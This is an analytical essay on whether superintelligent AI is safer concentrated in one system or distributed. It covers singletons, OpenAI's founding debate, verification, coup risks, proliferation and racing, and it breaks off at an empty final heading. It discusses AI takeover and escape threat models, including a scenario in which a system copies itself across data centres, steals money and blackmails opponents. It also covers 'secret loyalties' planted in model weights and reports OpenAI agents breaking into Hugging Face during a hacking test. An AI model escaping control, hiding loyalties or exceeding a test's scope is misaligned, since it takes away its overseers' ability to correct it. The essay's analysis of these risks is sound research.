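# Centralised and distributed superintelligent AI: concentrated power and whether it can be verified

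## What counts as centralised, distributed and verifiable

AI systems may one day exceed human ability in every area. If they do, one system, or one party in command of many systems, might become far stronger than everybody else. Or several systems and their owners might stay close enough in strength to restrain one another. People who work on AI safety have disagreed for more than a decade about which of these worlds is more dangerous. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone could know, before a single system gained that much power, what it would do with it.

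The dispute is hard to follow without some definitions, because people use "centralised" and "distributed" for several different things at once.

### The basic terms

*Superintelligence* means an AI system, or a group of systems acting as one, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. A program that beats every human at chess does not qualify, because it excels in only one field. The definition includes groups because a thousand capable systems working to a common plan might outdo any human organisation, even if none of them was remarkable on its own.

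The AI systems at issue are neural networks, which do a very large amount of arithmetic to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The arithmetic depends on the network's *weights*, numbers that are not written by hand but adjusted little by little during training until the outputs improve. When OpenAI (2015) announced its founding as a non-profit research company, it described the method as designing "architectures that can twist themselves into a wide range of algorithms" according to the data that developers feed them.

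Once training ends, the weights are a file. Loading that file onto suitable hardware creates a *copy*, one running instance of the model. Ten thousand copies can work on different tasks, with different instructions and documents, but they all share the same weights and whatever dispositions training left in them. Human organisations have no real equivalent, because ten thousand civil servants have different upbringings, and a few of them will leak, refuse or resign.

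A *controller* is a person or body whose instructions a system follows, or who can change or stop it. If several people give conflicting instructions, the controller is the one whose instructions take precedence. Someone who can steer a system only within limits that another party sets and can tighten is a user. A controller acts on the system itself. A court that orders a company to switch off a model acts on the company, so it is not a controller, though it may well be a check.

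A *check* is another party's ability to detect, block or reverse a use of power. Different parties often hold these abilities. A journalist may detect an abuse but be unable to block it, and a legislature may have the authority to reverse a decision it never hears about.

A system is *opaque* if nobody can reliably read its reasons for acting from its inner workings. A system can be opaque without being secret, since anyone who holds a model's weights can look at every number in the file and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. The remark about architectures that twist themselves into algorithms explains why. The developers designed the process that produced the program, so they never knew the program's reasons and couldn't write them down.

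### Verification and trust

*Verification* means establishing a claim about a system with evidence that a sceptical outsider can examine and reproduce. A demonstration that persuades only people who already trust the developer does not count. To reproduce the evidence, the outsider needs access to whatever the developer used to produce it.

Trust is reliance without evidence of that kind. People trust surgeons, for example, because of their training, their reputation and the threat of a lawsuit, and they are usually right to. But trust depends on facts about whoever is making the claim, whereas verification would work even if that party were lying.

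seL4, a microkernel (the small innermost part of an operating system), is a clear example of verifiability in ordinary software. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralised AI, presents it as a model of secure design. Each component can reach only the memory it has explicit permission to use, and there is a mathematical proof that this isolation holds. A sceptic can check the proof without having to trust the programmers. But the proof covers only which component can reach which memory, not whether the software running on top does anything sensible.

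Some claims about AI are much easier to verify than others. If a developer reports that a model solves four-fifths of the problems in an exam, an outsider with access to the model can repeat the exam. A report that the model has no hidden objective is harder to check because it is an *absence claim*, a claim that a system lacks some property. Even a long series of tests that find no hidden objective does not fully establish that the model has none.

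### Four questions behind the word "centralised"

In a *centralised system*, one model, or one party that controls models, has decisive capability. A *distributed design* divides capability, control or both among several systems or parties that can limit one another. Applying these definitions to a real arrangement requires answering four separate questions.

- How many different models are there?
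- How many copies are running?
- How many controllers are there?
- How many parties can stop the system, counting those who would have to do it against the controller's wishes?

None of these answers determines the others, and neither does the location of the hardware, which is what engineers often mean by a "distributed system". A company can run one model in data centres on five continents, which protects it against fires and power cuts, but the weights are the same in every building and one office can replace them all in an afternoon. Rival firms can also rent machines in the same building and remain rivals. At most, location affects who can stop the system, because a government can cut the power to buildings on its own soil, though the controller may already have moved the weights elsewhere.

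| Case | Different models | Copies running | Controllers | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model in a single government project | One | Few or many, as the project chooses | One: the office in command | That office; courts or a legislature, if they know enough to act |
| One company's model serving a billion users | One | Very many | One: the company | The company; governments with legal power over it |
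| Several rival companies' models | Several | Very many of each | One for each company | Each company, for its own model; governments, for companies within their reach |
| A model whose weights anyone can download | One at first, then modified versions as well | Unknown | Everyone who runs a copy | Each holder, for their own copy; nobody, for all of them |

The company with a billion users has one model and one controller, but it is the case most likely to mislead, because so many people using the model for their own purposes makes it look distributed. Users choose what to ask, but the company decides what the model will agree to do, and can change it for everybody at once or withdraw it. A dissatisfied user can leave, but this doesn't affect anyone else's use. If the weights held a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to serve one party's interests while the model appears to behave normally),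 all billion users would be dealing with it. The government project has the same number of models and controllers. The two cases differ in the last column because the company has a state above it, while the government project is subject only to what other branches of the same state can find out and enforce.

Rival companies bring several models and several controllers. Whether that makes the design distributed depends on the rivals' ability to limit one another, which the table cannot show. Company A cannot switch off company B's model. A's model checks B's only if it can detect, block or reverse what B's model does, and two strong systems that never interact, or that interact only through trade, may do none of these.

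Making a model's weights downloadable creates the largest number of controllers. No one can then stop the whole system, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have already saved. SiliconANGLE reported in 2026 that virtually all the major Chinese AI companies release their weights this way. Among leading American developers, OpenAI released two such models in 2025 but keeps its most powerful ones closed, and Anthropic has released none.

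Mixed arrangements are also possible. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a spectrum from one superintelligent system under one global authority to a loose network of AI agents, people and institutions that cooperate through shared rules, with a handful of national projects in between. Eric Drexler's proposal to build many narrow AI services instead of one general agent is also towards the distributed end. The spectrum is useful for quick comparison, but an arrangement can be centralised by its number of controllers and distributed by its number of models, or the reverse.

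### Singletons and multipolar worlds

Unlike the four questions, which describe systems, the older vocabulary describes whole worlds. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Among other powers, this agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

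Bostrom's concept of a singleton is broad. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and a democratic world republic could be one. A superintelligent machine would be one if nobody else were powerful enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also counted cases with no ruler, provided the world acted in a coordinated enough way. This could happen if every advanced culture came to hold the same fundamental values, or if a moral code spread everywhere and enforced itself because its followers favoured one another. A singleton might contain a huge variety of independent agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal state does, and it might hardly be noticeable from day to day if it only enforced a few background conditions. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. The essential property of a singleton is that it can solve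 global coordination problems, in which every party would gain if all held back but each is tempted not to.

A *multipolar* world, by contrast, is one in which several superintelligent systems or their owners hold comparable power.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom warned against equating a "singleton" with rule by a few. Many human wills together could shape a singleton, or a narrow interest could capture it. Somebody can therefore consistently oppose capture by a small group and still favour a singleton. In terms of the four questions, the term "singleton" specifies only that there is one agency at the top, not how many models that agency runs or how many people have a say in its decisions.

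### Where the dispute came from

Bostrom wrote that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and listed considerations on each side. It could prevent arms races and other collective disasters that independent powers might be unable to avoid. But if it went wrong, the whole civilisation would go wrong with it, without the remedies that exist when a single state fails, such as emigration, foreign intervention and the example of more successful neighbours. Social organisation had grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and then international bodies, and Bostrom thought it more likely than not that this trend would end in a singleton, which might then be permanently stable. An agency with a decisive technological lead, in AI for instance, could form one by preventing everyone else from catching up.

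His book *Superintelligence* (2014) returned to the singleton at length and brought these questions to a much larger audience. The 2017 paper cites the book for two problems that any highly advanced AI would pose. The *control problem* is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The *political problem* is how to ensure that the people or institutions that such AI empowers use it for the common good. The two are easy to confuse, but they call for different evidence because the political problem concerns the AI's controllers rather than the AI itself.

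OpenAI's founders started from the political problem. In June 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposed to Elon Musk a laboratory that would build general AI first and use it to empower individuals. In an email preserved in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he called this "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". OpenAI's public announcement on 11 December said that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and should be spread widely. The passage on OpenAI's site now reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", but the original almost certainly ended "as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, posted a copy with that ending for the Future of Life Institute the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the longer wording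 a day later.

OpenAI's founders explained their reasoning in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Musk described two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a small number, and placed OpenAI in the first. Altman wanted AI available to everyone and not "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good and that their collective force contains the bad ones, and he expected a great many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. If a single supremely powerful AI went wrong or fell into the wrong hands, he said, nothing would be left to counteract it. Bostrom quotes Musk as saying that the best defence against misuse is "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Elektor's *OpenAI*,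 a magazine item from December 2015, already contrasted a "centralized" superintelligence with a "distributed" one.

The blog's author replied within a week of the announcement, taking what he called a more Bostromian view. He objected that talk of who will use a superintelligence assumes the control problem is solved. He accepted that OpenAI's plan makes most sense if AI improves slowly and proves easy to control, because the remaining question is then who controls it. But if AI passes quickly from modest to superhuman ability and is hard to control, he thought sharing the research would let the least careful developer set the pace. The two sides were therefore answering different questions. They also had different expectations about how fast AI would improve and how hard it would be to control, which neither could then test. Krakovna (2016) reviewed the dispute the following summer in *Clopen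 AI* and found disagreement inside the AI safety community as well as outside it.

OpenAI's position was never simply that everyone should have everything. In November 2015, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published during a lawsuit with Musk, Altman proposed bylaws under which any technology that might endanger humanity would need the board's consent before release. That is a central veto, written in before the company opened. The same account, which is one litigant's version of events, has OpenAI refusing Musk's terms in 2017 because they would have given him unilateral control of the technology. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote to Musk and Altman that he and others shared Musk's fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, in an email that The Tech Emails reproduces. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches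 humans at most intellectual work.)

OpenAI also changed what it proposed to distribute. In its 2015 announcement, it wrote of spreading AI itself, but by the time it had 60 staff, its stated mission was to build safe AGI and spread its *benefits* as widely and evenly as possible. A company can distribute benefits to a billion people while keeping the weights and the final say, as in the second row of the table. OpenAI has nonetheless kept its founding conviction in its public language. It has since written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", and TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reports Altman warning against a future in which a few powerful companies control AI.

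## The argument against a single opaque system

Bostrom's control problem and political problem both become more serious if nobody can undo a mistake. The best-known argument against concentrating superintelligence in one system starts from this point and has four premises.

1. Nobody outside could stop or correct a superintelligent system that had no near rivals.
2. Power that nobody can correct afterwards is acceptable only if someone has established beforehand that its holder will behave well.
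3. Nobody can now establish beforehand that an opaque system will behave well.
4. Dividing capability among several systems or parties keeps correction possible, without anyone having to verify every part.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that nobody should now give a single opaque system that much power. The case for building several systems instead also requires premise 4. Someone who accepts the first three premises but rejects premise 4 should conclude that nobody ought to build superintelligence yet in any form.

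Premises 3 and 4 depend on evidence that is not yet available about how much testing and interpretability can reveal and whether several AI systems tend to fail together. Premises 1 and 2 rest mostly on reasoning about power, and they already need some revision.

### Who would hold the power

The "holder" of the power in premise 2 could be any of three parties. The system itself would hold the power if training had given it objectives that nobody intended and it acted on them. Its controllers would hold it if the system obeyed them. Someone who had secretly tampered with the system, such as an employee or a foreign intelligence service, would hold it if the weights contained a secret loyalty to them or if they had stolen the means of giving orders. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how AI companies govern the systems they use internally, notes that insiders or outside thieves who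 got hold of such a system could also use it to take power.

Evidence about one of these parties is of little use in judging the others. If a developer proved that its model always carries out its controller's instructions, that would settle the worry about the system's own objectives. But it would make the worry about the controllers worse, because the model would carry out their bad orders too. It also wouldn't protect anyone from a thief with the controller's password, because the model would obey the thief as well.

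| What someone has established | The system's own objectives | The controllers | A secret tamperer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model always carries out its controller's instructions | Covered | Not covered, and abuse becomes easier | Not covered if the tamperer has the controller's credentials |
| In tests, the model refuses a published list of harmful acts, whoever asks | Covers requests, but not what the model starts by itself | Covered until the controllers retrain the model | Not covered if a secret phrase switches the refusals off |
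| Nobody has changed the weights since training ended | Not covered, since training may have produced bad objectives | Not covered | Covers later changes, but not tampering with the training data |
| Courts and voters can remove the controllers | Not covered | Covers abuses that courts and voters find out about | Not covered, since the tamperer may hold no office |

A critic therefore needs premise 3 to hold for only one of the three parties, while a defender of a single system has to answer it for all three.

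### Why rulers have needed other people

Premise 1 has been false of every human ruler, because every ruler has depended on other people. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume asked how a few people govern so many when force is always on the side of the governed. He answered that governors, including tyrants, have "nothing to support them but opinion". A Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to win over his own guards.

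Hume gave a reason for this dependence in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). People are so nearly equal in bodily force, and even in mental powers before education, that only their own consent could at first have brought them under anyone's authority. (He was describing the earliest governments. The essay goes on to deny that most later ones rest on consent.)

*Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) applies Hume's remark to AI. It was the first post on the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, which studies how a free society could accommodate very powerful AI. States have needed large numbers of soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers to cooperate willingly. Ball thinks that autonomous machines may soon let a state use force without willing soldiers. The state might also automate most of its bureaucracy and draw its revenue from data centres instead of wages. People could then go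 on voting but have little say, because the state would no longer need their cooperation.

Ball inserts "popular" before "opinion" when quoting Hume, which changes the point slightly. Hume's emperor could do without popular opinion but not without the opinion of his guards, and AI labour could replace the guards too.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence over their societies, describes how security forces restrain a government. They can refuse particular orders, and if the government antagonises them too much, they can overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Automating the forces weakens both restraints. Protest also loses some of its effect, since a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it puts pressure on officials.

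Fewer people would also be needed to seize power in the first place. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom may talk or back out, but according to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a small group with highly advanced AI could carry one out. The paper also describes how power could shift to a company without anyone plotting to take it. The company develops intelligence analysis and cyberweapons that match a state's, without a state's democratic checks, and the government comes to rely on the company's system for critical operations.

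*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, makes the case about coups at greater length. It names three dangers: AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leaders, secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access for a few people to the capabilities most useful for seizing power. A head of state could exploit all three. A secret loyalty could also serve someone with no official position, which is why it matters to distinguish those who tamper with a system from those who control it.

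The argument from cooperation leaves open how much protection people would lose. Soldiers have often obeyed terrible orders, so the need for their cooperation was never a reliable safeguard. That need would also fade in stages. A system could surpass every human at thinking while people still built the robots, repaired the power lines and carried the guns, and those people could refuse to continue. No state has yet run without its people's labour, so the argument is a forecast. Its mechanism seems to me a sound reason to expect that people would lose protection, but it doesn't establish when.

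Ball's remedy is a balance of power in which no single actor, or small set of actors, can dominate the rest. He takes the phrase "parchment barriers" from James Madison, who used it in *Federalist* No. 48 to warn that written limits do not restrain power by themselves. The American founders tried to set ambition against ambition instead. But Ball does not want the most radical decentralisation possible, because he thinks a world in which any malicious individual could easily harm millions would also be badly balanced. He also thinks decentralisation would not remove the danger of AI acting outside human control. The essay gives only his own views, though his employer is one of the companies that might end up as a controller.

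### Whether outsiders could stop the system

Premise 1 is about a system with no near rivals, so it matters how a lead could grow that large. Under ordinary exponential growth, the leader's relative lead stays constant. If groups A and B both double their output every year and A is a year ahead, A always has twice as much as B. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth is super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, the leader's relative lead grows even though both groups are on the same curve.

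Suppose output equals one divided by the number of years left before some fixed date, and A is one year ahead of B. A produces 11% more than B when B has ten years left, twice as much when B has two, and eleven times as much when B has 1.1. No real economy could follow this curve to its end, but A might not need it to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by seizing sources of power that nobody has exploited yet. Cyberattacks would be especially attractive because a successful attack on an automated army can give the attacker control of it.

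If growth is slower, several groups may stay close together, and premise 1 will not apply to any of them. Premise 1 is conditional, so one can accept it without predicting that such a system will exist.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that people might never regain control if just one powerful system escaped. In its scenario, the system copies itself into scattered data centres, steals money online as North Korea has done, blackmails opponents and hacks robots to gain a physical foothold. The scenario shows how control could be lost, but not how likely that is. The real example it mentions, ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to cause harm, accomplished nothing. The scenario also begins with one individual releasing one agent, which could happen in a distributed world too. If the other strong systems in that world could not stop the agent either, premise 4 would be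 in doubt.

The usual objection to premise 1 is that any AI system needs chips and electricity, so people can switch it off. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that switching it off is often a practical and effective safeguard. Someone can disconnect a model that runs on known machines, or revoke its permissions. But the safeguard works only if people notice the danger in time, can reach the machines involved, and can stop them without causing something worse.

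A developer can be slow to notice that its AI system has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI didn't find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. It then moved to contain them. The agents had no decisive advantage over the rest of the world, so there was still time to respond after a week's delay. Automatic limits can avoid such delays by cutting a system off at a warning sign, before anybody understands what is wrong.

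The machines are harder to reach when many copies of a system run in different organisations and countries. Stopping every copy also does not undo what other people and programs have already done with the outputs. If hospitals, banks and supply chains rely on a system, its operators may have the legal right and the physical means to turn it off but not dare to, for fear of the disruption. Sienicki and Sienicki think that independent backups, staff who can still do the work, and rehearsed procedures would make it easier to turn off such a system.

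A system's controllers can turn it off if it misbehaves, provided that the other conditions hold, but they will not want to if they are the ones misbehaving. A government's power over the data centres on its own soil doesn't help when the government is the controller. A foreign chip supplier can refuse to sell more chips, but the ones already installed keep working.

The objection succeeds against some systems. Sienicki and Sienicki argue separately that intelligence does not amount to power without some means of action, such as tools, money, delegated authority or people who follow the system's advice. A superintelligent system that was confined to one building and that nobody depended on might be easy to stop. Premise 1 is more defensible if it requires both that the system has no near rivals and that the system, or whoever directs it, already has wide access to the means of action.

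### Why it matters whether an abuse can end

If whoever holds decisive power has a 2% chance of committing a serious abuse in any given year, the chance of at least one serious abuse over fifty years is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). To bring this below 5%, the yearly chance would have to fall to about 0.1%.

With odds like these, the expected time under abuse depends heavily on whether anyone can end an abuse once it starts. Suppose that voters, courts or rivals always end it after four years, and that another may begin later. At a 2% chance a year, the expected time under abuse is a little under four of the fifty years. If nobody can end it, the first abuse lasts for the rest of the period and the expected time rises to about 19 years. An uncorrectable power would need a yearly chance of abuse of roughly 0.3% to match the correctable one, and a lower chance over a longer period.

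The 2% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that each year's risk is independent of earlier years. That assumption suits human controllers reasonably well, since leaders change their minds, grow old and hand over to successors. It suits the system itself less well because, if its weights never change, the main uncertainty may be whether they contained a dangerous objective from the start. Each retraining would create a new chance of such an objective. The calculation also ignores that checks can deter abuses as well as end them.

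The example supports a moderate version of premise 2. Assurance beforehand can make up for the lack of correction afterwards, but it must be much stronger than what people ask of a politician, and stronger still the longer the power will last. Requiring certainty would be too strict, because no arrangement could provide it, including a distributed one.

States already tolerate some powers whose use nobody could reverse. A president may be able to order a nuclear strike, and no one has verified the president's character to a sceptic's satisfaction. But other nuclear powers give the president strong reasons to hold back, and the president's term ends. Under premise 1, these restraints are missing. A more serious reply, central to the case for a single system, is that refusing to trust one project might lead to something worse, such as a reckless race.

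### Authority that overseers cannot assess

People judge most authorities by their record rather than by advance proof of good conduct, which raises the question of why a superintelligent system couldn't earn trust the same way. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a deliberately favourable case. The system has a limited mandate, such as monitoring compliance with a treaty, and it at least tries to fulfil it. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the system, and must periodically renew its authority. Rost assesses this system against six conditions that an authority should meet, drawn mostly from political theory.

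| Condition | What it requires | Result in Rost's case |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Non-domination | The governed can contest and control the power over them | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | The system handles only what lower levels of government cannot | Fails, but better institutions might help |
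| Resilience | Government survives if the system fails | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Accountability | Overseers can see decisions, demand reasons and impose penalties | Depends largely on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Humans can correct the system or shut it down | Depends on technical progress, though this is contested |

The conclusion about legitimacy depends on a distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, although its developer kept its workings secret. COMPAS was opaque to the defendant, but it was a simple statistical model, so disclosure would have solved the problem. A superintelligent system might reason in ways that no human could follow even with full access. Better interpretability tools could fix opacity, but Rost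 thinks they would not be enough if the problem is incomprehensibility.

When one form of accountability is weak, another can make up for it. A central bank may explain itself poorly and still have to answer to a legislature that can replace its governor. These checks are independent only because legislators, with help from economists, can judge the bank's performance for themselves. If overseers cannot judge an AI system's performance, they cannot interpret what it discloses, evaluate its answers or tell when a penalty is warranted, so all three checks weaken together even if each still formally exists.

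The limits on the mandate would also come under pressure. Legislatures impressed by the system's results might give it more tasks through a series of votes, each reasonable on its own. In a crisis, the system might exceed its powers, do well, and receive approval afterwards. And since most problems of government overlap, someone could usually argue that a neighbouring problem fell within its remit.

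The condition of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people are unfree if someone has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if it is never used. On this view, premise 2 is too lenient, because even with perfect evidence that a system would always be kind, everyone would still live under a power they could not contest.

Rost sees two difficulties with judging the system by its track record. The system's actions may change the world so much that nobody can say how things would have gone without it, and it may understand the measures of its success well enough to shape them. A good record from a period when others could still intervene is also weak evidence about what happens once they can't.

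Rost considers the objection that a test built from democratic theory was bound to reject a superintelligent authority. He replies that the same test gives mixed results for existing institutions, which fairly answers the charge that it rejects everything. But he calls a difference in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer assess the system well enough for the usual mechanisms to work, so those mechanisms fail almost by definition. It is unclear whether a real superintelligence would pass that point, or whether people with good tools could still judge its decisions. Rost also says that several systems checking one another would change the analysis, especially for resilience and non-domination.

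### The objection that humans are opaque too

If opacity rules out a superintelligent system, it might seem to rule out human government as well. People elect presidents even though nobody can read a president's reasons from a brain scan.

The comparison shows that opacity alone does not make power unacceptable. But societies have coped with opaque people by limiting what any one of them can do alone. Leaders need helpers, have rivals of similar ability and eventually die. People also understand one another's motives fairly well, because they have similar minds. A patient reader can follow even a long legal judgment. Officials, unlike copies of one model, differ enough that some may refuse an order. A single superintelligent system would be opaque and would lack these limits.

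In some respects AI is easier to examine than people. Developers can put a model through thousands of staged situations, restore it to the same state each time and inspect every number inside it, none of which they could do with a candidate for office. An AI system might therefore become easier to verify than a person, but the people controlling it would be no less opaque.

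## The case for a single system

Someone can believe that no opaque system should be trusted with uncorrectable power and still prefer one such system to many, if many would be more dangerous. Four arguments support that preference. Dangerous abilities spread once many parties have them. Rivals neglect precautions to stay ahead. A balance among many systems might break down and leave one of them in control anyway. And a ruler with nothing to fear might behave far better than past rulers have.

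### Dangerous abilities in many hands

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies), and the rest have been shades of grey (mixed blessings and moderately harmful technologies). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

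Nuclear weapons have not devastated civilisation because they are hard to make. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and only nine states have one. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anybody could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long. Closing every physics department would have left the dismissed physicists wondering why, and no police force could have collected all the glass. People's motives vary so much that somebody would soon have destroyed a city out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

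The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing highly illegal acts, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

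Widely shared artificial superintelligence (ASI) could be a black ball, since a system that can invent weapons puts all of them within its holder's reach. The August 2026 essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* contrasts such AI with a gun, which gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power. An AI system that can build better AI is more like a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon.

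Suppose 1,000 independent parties each hold a superintelligent AI system, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of misusing it catastrophically. The chance that all of them refrain for a year is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. Over five years, that chance exceeds 99%. If only one such party held a system, the risk would be 0.1% a year.

Improving people's motives would not help much. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person or thousands to devastate civilisation with a new technology, and halving their number would help only if there are enough of them now and half as many would be too few.

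Bostrom therefore considers much stronger policing and global governance. In his most vivid illustration, everybody wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and an officer reviews anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides, which he considers well known, and he does not claim that the benefits outweigh them. The August essay uses the same problem to argue for concentration. As factories and computers become smaller and more efficient, stopping people from secretly building superweapons would require close monitoring of every site, and whoever ran the monitoring would have the concentrated power that distribution was supposed to avoid.

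The 63% figure assumes that the holders' risks are independent and that nobody defends against them. The risks might instead depend on a shared unknown, such as whether the technology can do this kind of damage at all. If it is equally likely that all holders have a yearly chance of 0.2% or that all have a chance of zero, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance of a catastrophe in the first year falls to 43%. Defence makes a bigger difference, because if defenders stop 99 of every 100 attempts, the yearly chance falls from 63% to about 1%, although the chance over fifty years is still 39%.

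Whether defenders can do so well depends partly on how much effort they put in. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers who have modelled conflict between AI systems, give the example of software flaws. An attack works if the attacker finds a flaw that the defender hasn't fixed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, all equally easy to find. If each side finds one, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the one the attacker found. If the defender has fixed 95, an attacker who finds one of the original 100 will fail 95% of the time. A little defensive effort therefore achieves little, but a lot can stop most attacks, and AI can supply a great deal of effort.

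There is some evidence that it already does. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI progress, counted around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations disclosed in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws by itself. But Anthropic had given the model to selected partners before the public release so that they could find and fix flaws first, so the episode is better evidence for giving defenders a head start than for giving everybody access. Defence is also unusually easy in software, since a company can patch a program far faster than a health service can vaccinate a population against a new pathogen.

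The danger from proliferation is a strong reason to limit the most destructive capabilities to a few holders, but it gives little reason to prefer one holder to several. Reducing the number of holders from 1,000 to ten lowers the yearly risk from 63% to about 1%. Going from ten to one lowers it by less than one further percentage point, and also removes every rival that might have corrected the remaining holder.

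Bostrom's hypothesis also covers the dangers of having only a small number of holders. He imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track. Each superpower could then have destroyed the other's weapons by striking first, so mutual fear might have started a war that neither wanted.

### Racing between rivals

Developers who fear coming second have a reason to skip safety work and may not dare to pause even when they are worried about their own systems. A single project would have nobody to race. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, examines this claim for a merger of all Western efforts to build AGI. Forethought presents it as a rough note, but it separates the merger's effects unusually carefully.

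A single project would probably reduce racing between Western companies. The reduction might be modest, because teams within one project can still compete, and because governments could restrain a race between several companies by regulating them. Competition also has some safety benefits, since it encourages companies to look for faults in one another's systems, to publish safety research to look responsible, and to build safer products when customers can tell the difference. A fair comparison is therefore between one project and several well-regulated ones.

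The effect on racing with China is harder to judge, and Forethought cannot say whether racing would increase or decrease overall. Pooling all Western chips would speed up development and might lengthen the American lead, which could let the United States slow down when AI becomes most dangerous. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to slow the American project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. The merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. A government that had created it to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

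Centralisation would have similarly mixed effects on security against theft. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to spend on each, with help from the state. It would also be a more valuable target and might attract more serious attacks before its defences were ready. If it grew much larger than the companies it replaced, it could have more staff and buildings for spies to exploit. Governments could instead require strong security from several companies. Forethought thinks a merger would make the weights harder to steal but would give thieves a stronger motive. A merger might keep out weaker thieves, but it would do less against China, which has the resources and would have the most to gain.

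Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would combine the resources of all its predecessors and leave no Western competitor with both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. An insider could more easily plant a secret loyalty in its AI without being caught. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, which would leave the rest of the world weaker by comparison. It would also become closer to the American government, because the president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

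Good design could reduce these dangers. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them, and the law could forbid it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But a powerful project might ignore these policies, or a government might repeal them. A company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive, whatever the policy is.

Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good on balance, and that anybody who is very confident it would be is mistaken. It tentatively judges that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. That judgement depends on how one weighs a somewhat greater chance of dictatorship against possible gains in safety, and nobody has reliable estimates of either.

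A supporter of a single system could reply that Forethought considered only a merger of Western companies, which would leave the race with China in place, whereas a single project for the whole world would end it. Such a project could come about in two ways. Governments could agree to create it, but if they trusted one another enough to do that, they could probably also agree to slow down their separate projects. Or one side could win the race, but then the single project would come too late to prevent it.

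The race also gets worse if developers believe that whoever comes first will control the future, because every month then matters. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, points out in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that developers have much less reason to hurry if nobody can gain a lasting advantage, since they would lose only some market share by arriving a few months late. The racing argument is therefore strongest if one system is likely to dominate in any case.

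### Whether a balance could last

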